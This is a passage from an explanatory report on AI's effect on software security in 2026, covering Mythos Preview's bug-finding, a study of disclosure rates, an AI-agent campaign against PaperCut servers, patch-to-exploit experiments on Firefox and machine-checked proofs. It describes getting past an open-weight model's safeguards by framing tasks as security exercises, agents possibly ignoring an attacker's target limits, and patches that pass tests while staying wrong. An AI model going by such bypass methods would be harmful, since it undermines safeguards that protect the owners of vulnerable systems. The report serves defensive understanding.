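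Mozilla concluded from this that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now hope to find them all. It argued that attackers had an advantage as long as human experts could find bugs that automated tools missed, because an attacker could spend months of expert work on a single bug. Mozilla had found no type of bug that people could find and the model could not. The model had also found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so Mozilla doubts that future models will reveal entirely new kinds of flaws in software that people designed to be understandable.

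Even though a program of finite length contains a finite number of flaws, defenders need to remove them faster than programmers add new ones. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all the existing ones. The jump from 22 fixes to 271 shows that the search had improved, but not that few flaws were left. Better evidence that few remain would be a series of equally thorough searches that each found fewer bugs than the last, and neither of Mozilla's posts contains one.

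Mozilla plans to scan each code change as its engineers add it. In the equation from the previous chapter, this would lower *a*, the rate at which new flaws arrive. But Mozilla warns in a footnote that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding bugs could then grow as fast as the models improve.

Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* gives the 271 flaws as an example of vulnerabilities that "will never again be available to attackers". This is true for up-to-date copies of Firefox. Attackers could still use the published fixes to build exploits against people who have not updated. They could use detailed bug reports the same way, so Mozilla normally keeps those private for several months after a fix.

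### Mosk's comparison with firms that had no access

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records of software flaws to examine what early access did across the industry, which evidence from one browser cannot show. He collected all 176,384 flaws that received an identifier in the main international list and became public between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 more from China's national database. He then matched the flaws to the companies whose products they affected, to the people who found them, where recorded, and to two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

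His main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026. On one side are 13 Glasswing firms, namely the 12 launch partners (counting Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. On the other are 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models. The Chinese firms provide an estimate of how disclosures would have changed without Glasswing. The equation is

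log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than a small router maker. The month effect accounts for changes that affect all the firms at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth in disclosures that came with access.

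Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784) relative to the Chinese firms. This amounts to about 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that had been disclosing 29. Disclosures of flaws with above-average potential for damage rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

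Anthropic also bars Russian firms. Adding them to the comparison barely changed the result, but this is a weak check because the nine Russian firms had only 10 flaws in total during the period.

Chinese secrecy rules could distort the comparison with China. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If the authorities had tightened secrecy in April, the Glasswing firms would have seemed to pull ahead for reasons unrelated to the model. Mosk found no sign of this. Monthly disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from about 157 before the launch to 193 after it.

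Other results in the study suggest that Mythos Preview may not account for the whole increase. Chinese firms also could not use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to 0.486, which corresponds to an increase of about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

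Relative to 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%. This comparison covers just the first two months after the launch. Some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that got early access, which would hide part of the effect. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 120%, and even 40% would be large.

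The clearest sign that the model mattered is that the number of flaws credited to the Glasswing firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. But reports by others also rose, from 18 to 54, mostly from people and teams with no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so at least part of the increase probably came from the wider spread of AI tools.

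### Fixing speed and outside researchers

Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies, records when it reports each flaw and when the company releases a fix. Glasswing firms fixed the flaws it reported about as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for publicly known flaws.

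A large backlog could exist without appearing in Mosk's data, even though this result seems to contradict Anthropic's account of a bottleneck. His records cover only flaws that somebody had already disclosed, and nearly all of those in his test of the companies' speed already had a fix. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones within weeks. The firms he studied also have paid security teams, unlike many of the projects that asked Anthropic to slow down.

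He also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected, judging by researchers without that focus. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop finding flaws altogether. Mosk concludes that they moved to code the model had not reached, so some of the benefit spread beyond the firms with access.

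The shift was small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it was about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Part of the shift may be a continuation of a decline that began in 2025.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Attackers also learn where to look from every published flaw, so doubling the number of disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk found no evidence that it did. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share exploited within three months, which was 1.9% before the launch, also fell by about two thirds relative to the 26 large firms outside China.

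The number of exploited flaws did not fall in the same way. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. A share can fall simply because the total has grown, and Mosk himself attributes the fall to "dilution". His figures allow a rough test of how much dilution can explain. If 6.5 flaws are 1.9% of the total, the firms were disclosing about 340 a month. The table keeps the number exploited at 6.5 and changes only the total:

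| Disclosures a month | Exploited within three months | Share exploited | Fall in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (before the launch) | 6.5 | 1.9% | – |
| 570 (two thirds more) | 6.5 | 1.1% | 40% |
| 680 (twice as many) | 6.5 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1,020 (three times as many) | 6.5 | 0.6% | 67% |

According to Mosk, disclosures rose by at least two thirds over the period of this comparison. That increase would explain a fall of 40% to 50%, which is most of the two-thirds fall. Disclosures would have had to triple to explain all of it.

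The rest could be a real reduction in attacks, a change among the comparison firms, or chance. Mosk estimates that the number of exploited flaws, relative to the other large firms, fell by about a third after the launch. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%, so we cannot tell from the data whether attackers exploited fewer flaws. He calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

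The share of flaws that were zero-days, meaning that attackers were already using them when they became public, fell by about 60% to 70%. Dilution affects this figure even more strongly, so the fall doesn't show that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. Companies often learn of a zero-day because they detect an attack, but when a model finds a flaw by searching code, usually nobody is attacking it yet. Adding hundreds of these flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If defenders were finding the flaws first, the number of zero-days should fall, but it stayed at about four a month. Mosk notes that a fall may take longer to appear, because most of the exploits attackers used in those months were probably developed before April.

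The study offers some reassurance about publishing so many flaws. By a standard scoring system, the new flaws looked as likely to be exploited as the old ones, and researchers published exploit code for them at about the usual rate. Yet attackers did not visibly exploit them within three months. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate increase.

Attackers may have limited time and exploit only the most profitable flaws. If so, many of the flaws Glasswing removed would have gone unused anyway, at least until attackers had better models of their own. Mosk also could not observe whether users had installed the patches, so his results cover the companies' repairs, not the security of users' machines.

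### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

A head start helps defenders more if other models are far behind, and Schneier doubted that they were. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was comparable to Mythos Preview. He also pointed out that Mythos Preview was very expensive to run and that hints about its abilities could raise Anthropic's valuation. But he agreed that AI models in general had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws.

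In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

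According to Epoch AI, the two models had looked similar because some testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and other tests were too easy to show a difference. On a harder test that required working exploits, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving quickly.

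Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than in an average month of 2025. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI thought the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which would save the people who check reports a lot of time.

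It also cited curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which several AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw there, perhaps because few were left, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model outdid the earlier tools. However, Axios later reported that Aisle, an AI security company, had found six of 18 newly disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview had found one. That curl still had flaws despite being one of the most heavily audited programs in the world should temper Mozilla's hope of finding them all.

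*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's founder Stanislav Fort, makes the most direct challenge to Anthropic's account. Fort tested eight smaller, cheaper models on flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. On a harder flaw in OpenBSD, one model worked out the whole problem, a second worked out part of it, and another classed the code as robust. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

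The main weakness of this test is that Fort gave the models the relevant code and some background about it. Mythos Preview had to find the right place in a huge amount of code, which may be most of the work. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not cover searching a whole project.

Another objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who found that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. Fort then ran the patched and unpatched code through six models, three times each. All six detected the flaw every time, but only one also classified the patched code as safe every time. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will never miss a flaw, but maintainers who are already short of time could not use it. Fort replied that a well-built system would filter out these false alarms.

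The small models also did not reproduce Mythos Preview's most inventive step, which was to deliver the attack code in 15 separate requests because the FreeBSD flaw left room for only about a third of it. Some of the small models suggested other workarounds, which Fort did not test.

Aisle's results with its full system are stronger evidence for his view. Before Anthropic's announcement, the system had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and more than 180 across over 30 projects. Aisle sells this system, but the projects' own maintainers confirmed the flaws. Fort went further in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claiming that the system matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-days. Aspen Digital describes a similar demonstration by Niels Provos, who used a harness with publicly available Claude models to replicate findings by Mythos Preview.

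The head start therefore seems to have been larger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Withholding the model probably made attacks harder for a while, though perhaps not for long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

Organisations outside Glasswing did not need to wait for access to start looking for flaws in their software. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies that panicked about being left out could run an ordinary model on their own code and find "a ton of vulnerabilities". But Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC said that many medium-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered hacking. A cheap model can give such a company a long list of flaws in an afternoon, but the company may have nobody to fix them.

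## The PaperCut attacks and the delay in installing patches

PaperCut is a program that schools and offices use to manage and charge for printing. On Thursday, August 27, 2026, the company behind it published an advisory about flaws in the software. By the following Wednesday, an attacker directing hundreds of AI agents had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers by luring them to its own sensors, identified 395 organisations among the victims.

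The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside OpenAI's Codex harness. OpenAI's own models played no part. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe the model as a cheap open-weight one. GreyNoise had been watching one of the attacker's machines since early July because of earlier attacks on other companies' equipment, so it could time most of the steps to the second:

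| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 27 | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and both versions of the program, with and without the fix |
| August 31, 16:09 | The attacker's software lists 462 servers that may be vulnerable |
| August 31, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
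| September 1, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| September 1, 23:12 | More than 223 servers broken into |
| September 2, 15:45 | Last break-in, for a total of at least 440 |

A person chose the target and set the limits. Early on, the agents stopped to ask permission to continue. Later they worked more independently, and at one point found and fixed a bug in their own attack software.

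The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, also gave the agents a list of 28 countries to leave alone, starting with Russia and China. Even so, 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise does not know why. The agents may have ignored the instruction, or the free database the attacker used to match internet addresses to countries may have contained errors.

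Schools and other educational institutions owned 204 of the servers, or 46%. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut, so the number does not show that schools patch later than banks do.

The attacker collected login details from 280 of the servers but took full control of the network at only 12 organisations. This is little evidence of how well the other networks would have held up, because the attacker did not try to go further in all of them. Gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise could not tell whether the aim was to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to other criminals. Going by GreyNoise's report, the campaign was very large, but the attacker had not yet stolen much and it was nowhere near a catastrophe.

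### Why the fix did not protect the servers

A fixed version of PaperCut existed by August 31, when the attacker downloaded it, but it protected a server only after someone installed it there. PaperCut also sells a cloud version, but the attacker targeted the versions that customers run on their own machines.

A technician who worked only on weekdays had Friday and Monday to install the fix before the main campaign began on Tuesday morning. That Monday was a public holiday in England, where many of the 59 British servers presumably were.

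Meanwhile, the patch helped the attacker. The agents compared the old and new versions of the software and had a working exploit within four hours of starting. A patch makes owners who install it safer, but it may leave those who don't worse off, because anyone can now look up a flaw that nobody knew about before.

A rough model shows how much the attacker's speed matters. Suppose that half of the servers that still lack a patch receive it every *h* days. After *t* days, the share without the patch is

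2^(−t/h)

The table gives the share of servers that are still open when the exploit is ready. The numbers are illustrative.

| Exploit ready after | Half patched every 10 days | Half patched every 2 days | Half patched every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 23% | less than 0.1% | almost none |
| 4 days | 76% | 25% | almost none |
| 12 hours | 97% | 84% | 25% |

Patching half of the remaining vulnerable servers every two days protected almost all of them when attackers needed three weeks, but it leaves 84% open if attackers need only 12 hours. The model overstates how quickly the slowest owners patch, because it assumes that everyone patches eventually, and some never do.

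At some organisations hit in the PaperCut campaign, the attacker got from the print server to the rest of the network through two other flaws that had been in the public catalogue since 2021 but that the victims had never patched. At others, the attacker did not need a second flaw, because the organisation had given PaperCut administrator privileges or installed it on the machine that manages everyone's accounts.

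### Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox

PaperCut's customers could have installed the fix. In October, Epoch AI tested a situation in which users don't yet have one to install. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it releases the version that contains them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw.

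*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could see through this. The study used GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money. The model got a copy of the current Firefox, some simple tools, and the information that was public on the day that version came out. This cut-off was the most important control, since Mozilla's later advisories would have revealed where to look.

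The researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached ordinary users, and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. It had to work out which changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, even if they clicked on nothing.

GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. In terms of the table above, every up-to-date user was still exposed when the exploit was ready, no matter how quickly they usually installed updates.

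The $1,000 figure excludes a lot of preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would not need all of that, because the environment was built partly to keep the model from reading later information. A first attack by someone starting from nothing would probably cost an amount between the two figures.

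The six successes were also less independent than they look, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with the same unpublished flaw. Without the unpublished flaw, Firefox's other protections would have kept the model away from the file. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder, at least until someone finds another flaw that serves the same purpose. The experiment also showed more than an ability to read patches, because a patch alone was not enough.

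Ament and colleagues tried the same thing on Google's Chrome browser, spent about another $100,000 and failed. They don't think this is strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Still, the result shows that a published fix does not guarantee a working attack, even with a large budget.

The experiment also did not show that criminals were doing this to Firefox users. But *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them.

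Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It then tried 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and built exploits from eight of those too. The PaperCut attacker also worked from the finished program rather than from a public record of code changes.

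### How long the head start lasted

Project Glasswing was supposed to give defenders time before attackers had similar models. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that such models "have now arrived". Z.ai had released GLM 5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Other measurements suggest that GLM 5.3 had not quite caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that would place it at their level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months during most of 2025.

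The exact gap between weaker and stronger models hardly matters to the owner of an unpatched server. The PaperCut attacker did well with a cheap model, and GLM 5.3 was good enough for the Firefox work.

Safeguards did not hinder Epoch AI either. It presented its task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused a request. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with the results for GLM 5.3.

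This complicates the case for finding and fixing as many flaws as possible, because each published fix protects the people who install it but also gives attackers a hint about flaws in everyone else's machines. Thomas Mosk saw no clear sign of attackers using such hints against the Glasswing firms' products, but those large companies' customers may update faster than people running neglected print servers.

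### Who patches late

The victims of the PaperCut attacks included many of the small organisations that Steve Blank had worried about. Besides servers at schools, the attacker broke into 21 at charities and religious organisations, 13 at libraries and archives, and eight in health and social care. In places like these, the person who manages the print server may also look after the phones and projectors. Another 25 servers belonged to printer resellers and companies that manage computers for others, so paying someone else to look after a system does not guarantee that it will be patched.

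Money is part of the reason. *Cyber chief*, an announcement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to old weaknesses that AI can now find. An organisation that bought a system ten years ago and never budgeted to replace it may be unable to install the latest version, which needs a newer machine.

Patches for industrial equipment can be delayed for a different reason. A factory or water company may run a controller around the clock and be able to restart it only during a planned shutdown. If shutdowns happen once a year, a patch released a week after one must wait 51 weeks for the next. The operator may have good safety reasons to wait, since a failed update to a pump controller can do more immediate damage than a failed update to a printer.

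The problem is even worse for devices whose manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them. Nobody will write patches for these devices, so getting better at finding their flaws mostly helps attackers. When old and new models share code, a fix for the new model can also reveal a flaw in the old one that nobody will fix.

Even owners who want to patch promptly now have more updates to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. By November the surge had come, and Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming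 months, warns cyber chief*).

The work is somewhat less than one would expect from these numbers, because installing an update with 500 fixes takes about as long as installing one with five. But the larger update changes more of the program, so more could break and more needs testing beforehand. Skipping the tests risks the kind of outage that Senator Mark Warner blamed on rushed patching.

Some organizations have also found it harder to hire outside help. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported on December 1 that some security firms could not handle the increase in attacks, though other firms disagreed. When these firms are short of staff, large customers with standing contracts will probably get help before a school that calls for the first time.

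### The rise in attacks and the case for ordinary precautions

For much of 2026, officials expected a rise in AI-assisted attacks but had not yet seen one. In late September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Officials said much the same at the start of November. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

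The statements are compatible. Attacks could have grown while discoveries of flaws grew much faster. Attacks that use AI could also become more common just because existing criminals have changed their tools, with little change in the total number of attacks. Still, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that private security firms were tracking a rise too.

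The NCSC attributes the increase largely to freely available software that lets AI agents run attacks, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The software was originally designed for red teaming, which means attacking an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences. The most prominent example is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

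Yet the agency was fairly reassuring. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its judgement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they break in through old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections. They are also noisy, so a watchful defender can detect them easily, at least for now.

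The PaperCut campaign largely supports this. The attack failed against a server behind a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the program. Installing the fix over the weekend would have kept the attacker out, and installing the 2021 patches would have closed one of the routes from the print server to the rest of the network. GreyNoise also concluded that traditional hardening still helps against attackers who use AI.

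This is good evidence that hardening works where people do it, but weaker evidence that it will solve the problem, because good practice includes installing patches promptly and these organisations mostly don't. A library with no technician could have prevented the attack, but it still has no technician to do the work. David Chismon, one of the officials behind the reassuring judgement, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

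Organisations are also now expected to patch faster. On December 1, after two models had broken through the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, the NCSC told organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A school that patched its print server within a week would have been doing well a few years ago, but would be late under this guidance.

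Some attacks begin before a patch exists, so even installing it immediately would be too late. The two PHP flaws that attackers tried to exploit in October had leaked early, and Ezra and Zhang report that Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempts 12 hours before a fix was available. Only other layers of protection could have helped during those hours.

### Closing the gap, or living with it

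Automatic updates are the most obvious remedy for the delay that hurt PaperCut's customers. They move the work from thousands of owners to one vendor, which has the staff and knows the code. They would help less with the delay that Epoch AI exploited, which occurs before the vendor releases the fix. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes visible at a random moment and goes out in the next weekly release, it waits three and a half days on average, while GLM 5.3 needed at most two days.

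Automatic updates have risks, too. A faulty update reaches everyone before anyone has noticed the fault, and an attacker who takes over the vendor can use the same channel to reach all its customers. Vendors can reduce the first risk by updating a small share of machines first and watching for problems, but this gives attackers more time to attack the rest. Waiting a few hours is probably a sensible compromise for a browser, but the owner of a medical device or a pump controller will often want a person to approve the update.

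Isolation works without a patch, which makes it the best option for old industrial equipment. The PaperCut attacker used an internet-scanning service to help build the list of targets, so a print server reachable only from inside the school would not have been on it. The school would lose some convenience, such as printing from home. Isolation inside the network matters as well. On Windows, PaperCut runs by default with the highest privileges on its machine, so an attacker who takes over the program also controls the machine. If the vendor lowered that default, every new customer would be safer without having to do anything.

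But no one can isolate a browser from the internet, since people use it to open untrusted web pages. Browsers rely on internal barriers instead, and GLM 5.3 needed the extra, unpublished flaw to get past those in Firefox.

The last remedy is to tell attackers less. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, move fixes from test versions to the main release faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at the same time if an attacker could combine the flaws. Mozilla was already withholding the descriptions of its fixes, but GLM 5.3 recognised the fixes anyway, so their code has to stay private too. This is awkward for open-source projects, where volunteers normally review each other's changes in public, because a fix that only a few people have seen is more likely to contain a mistake.

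Someone can also discover a secret flaw before there is any patch code to read. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public patch, from little more than a rumour of what it was about. Another programmer, Simon Willison, concluded that open-source projects would need new ways of handling reports of flaws, because they currently discuss a flaw privately for some time before releasing the fix.

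Keeping quiet for a few days therefore helps people whose machines update as soon as the fix is out, but not those who install it a month later, because by then the attacker has had the update for weeks. If the manufacturer no longer exists, the owner can only put the device behind a firewall, unplug it or buy a new one.

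## Machine-written patches and proofs

PaperCut's customers had a patch to install, but many of the flaws that Project Glasswing found had no patch, because maintainers could not write and check fixes as fast as the model found bugs. Models can also write patches, and in 2026 they began to prove that some widely used programs contain no flaws of certain kinds. If such proofs became routine, programmers could remove those flaws before anyone had to install a fix.

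### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public contest in automatic patching predates the 2026 models. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with a similar agency for health research. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist built a system that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, and could not intervene once the final began. The systems spent about 143 hours searching 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws.

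DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, given at the award ceremony, reported that the teams' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers later found that they had planted only 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

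Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while those in second and third place stopped working partway through. A single basic technique could find about half of the planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that did nothing but apply the basics reliably would have finished in the top three.

### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

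A patch usually has to pass three automatic checks. The program must still compile, the input that used to crash it must no longer do so, and the project's own tests must still pass. If a reviewer is available, they then read the patch.

Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, a crashing input for each of the 63 planted flaws. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 of them, or 84%, but two reviewers who read the patches found a correct one for only 33, or 52%. A second agent, built specially for patching, passed the checks for 57 flaws and correctly fixed 31.

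In the hospital program, for example, suppose the crashing input is a title of 5,000 characters. A patch that rejects titles over 4,000 characters stops that crash and passes all the old tests, because the hospitals' scanners never send more than 80 characters. But an attacker can still get in with a title of 3,000 characters. Another patch might cut every title to 100 characters, which closes the hole but could leave two patients' documents with the same title.

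Agents in the competition made mistakes of both kinds. Some programs contained an infinite loop, and the agents limited the number of iterations instead of correcting the loop. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another removed a memory error but introduced a leak. A maintainer who accepts a bad patch also closes the report, so the flaw remains and nobody is looking for it any more.

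About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 32% and 23% for two other finalists. Before submitting a patch, the more accurate systems tested it against several crashing inputs, ran a fuzzer on the repaired program, or had a model criticise the patch.

The agents in this experiment ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, got 16 proposed fixes for one software package from Claude Opus 5.5 with a couple of short prompts. But even when a better model writes the patch, tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

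### A small proof

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification, and it covers all inputs at once. Here is the part of the hospital program that stores a title, with the missing check restored. The memory reserved for the title has 200 slots, numbered 0 to 199.

```
store(title):
    n = length of title
    if n > 200: reject the title and stop
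    i = 0
    while i < n:
        slot[i] = title[i]
        i = i + 1
```

The specification has two parts:

1. Whatever the title, the program writes only to slots 0 to 199.
2. If the title has at most 200 characters, the program stores all of it, unchanged.

The proof depends on a statement that is true every time the computer reaches the top of the loop: 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 200, and the first *i* characters are already in place. It is true at the start because *i* is 0 and the program has already rejected any title longer than 200 characters. Each round runs only if i < n, so *i* is at most 199 and slot *i* exists. The round then copies one character and adds 1 to *i*, which keeps the statement true. Since *i* grows every round, the loop must eventually reach i = n and end, with the whole title in place.

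A proof assistant, a program such as Rocq or Lean, checks each of these steps. Testing every title would be impossible, because there are about 10²⁸³ possible titles of 200 letters. A failed proof often indicates a bug. For example, if the programmer had typed 201 instead of 200 in the check, the proof would fail at the step where *i* reaches 200, since slot 200 doesn't exist.

The second part of the specification matters as much as the first. A program that rejected every title would satisfy the first part perfectly.

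### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs like this have existed for decades, but they were extremely laborious for real programs. The operating-system kernel seL4, verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). When language models first became useful for this work, an expert still had to direct them. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal-methods company Galois, describes Claude Code completing many complex steps by itself while a person acted as its "project manager".

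In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported on a project with Theorem, a verification company. In that project, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tested with fuzzers.

The project's main shortcut was to reuse those fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds an input to part of a library and watches for a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software automatically converted the tests into specifications. A test that one input does not crash the program became a statement that no input does. Claude then had to prove these statements, and the proofs came to about 180 million lines.

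Failed proofs often pointed to real bugs. Claude found hundreds that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML, a common data format. Proof is a better way to check a patch than the three automatic checks in DARPA's competition, because a patch that only moves the crash to a different input will not pass.

At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines a year per person, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years, but this comparison overstates Claude's achievement because machine-written proofs can be long-winded and the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that its kernel does what a detailed specification says it should, while Claude mostly proved that programs do not crash. A program that never crashes can still make other errors, such as displaying the wrong patient's records. In one case Claude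 went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for a compression format follows the published standard.

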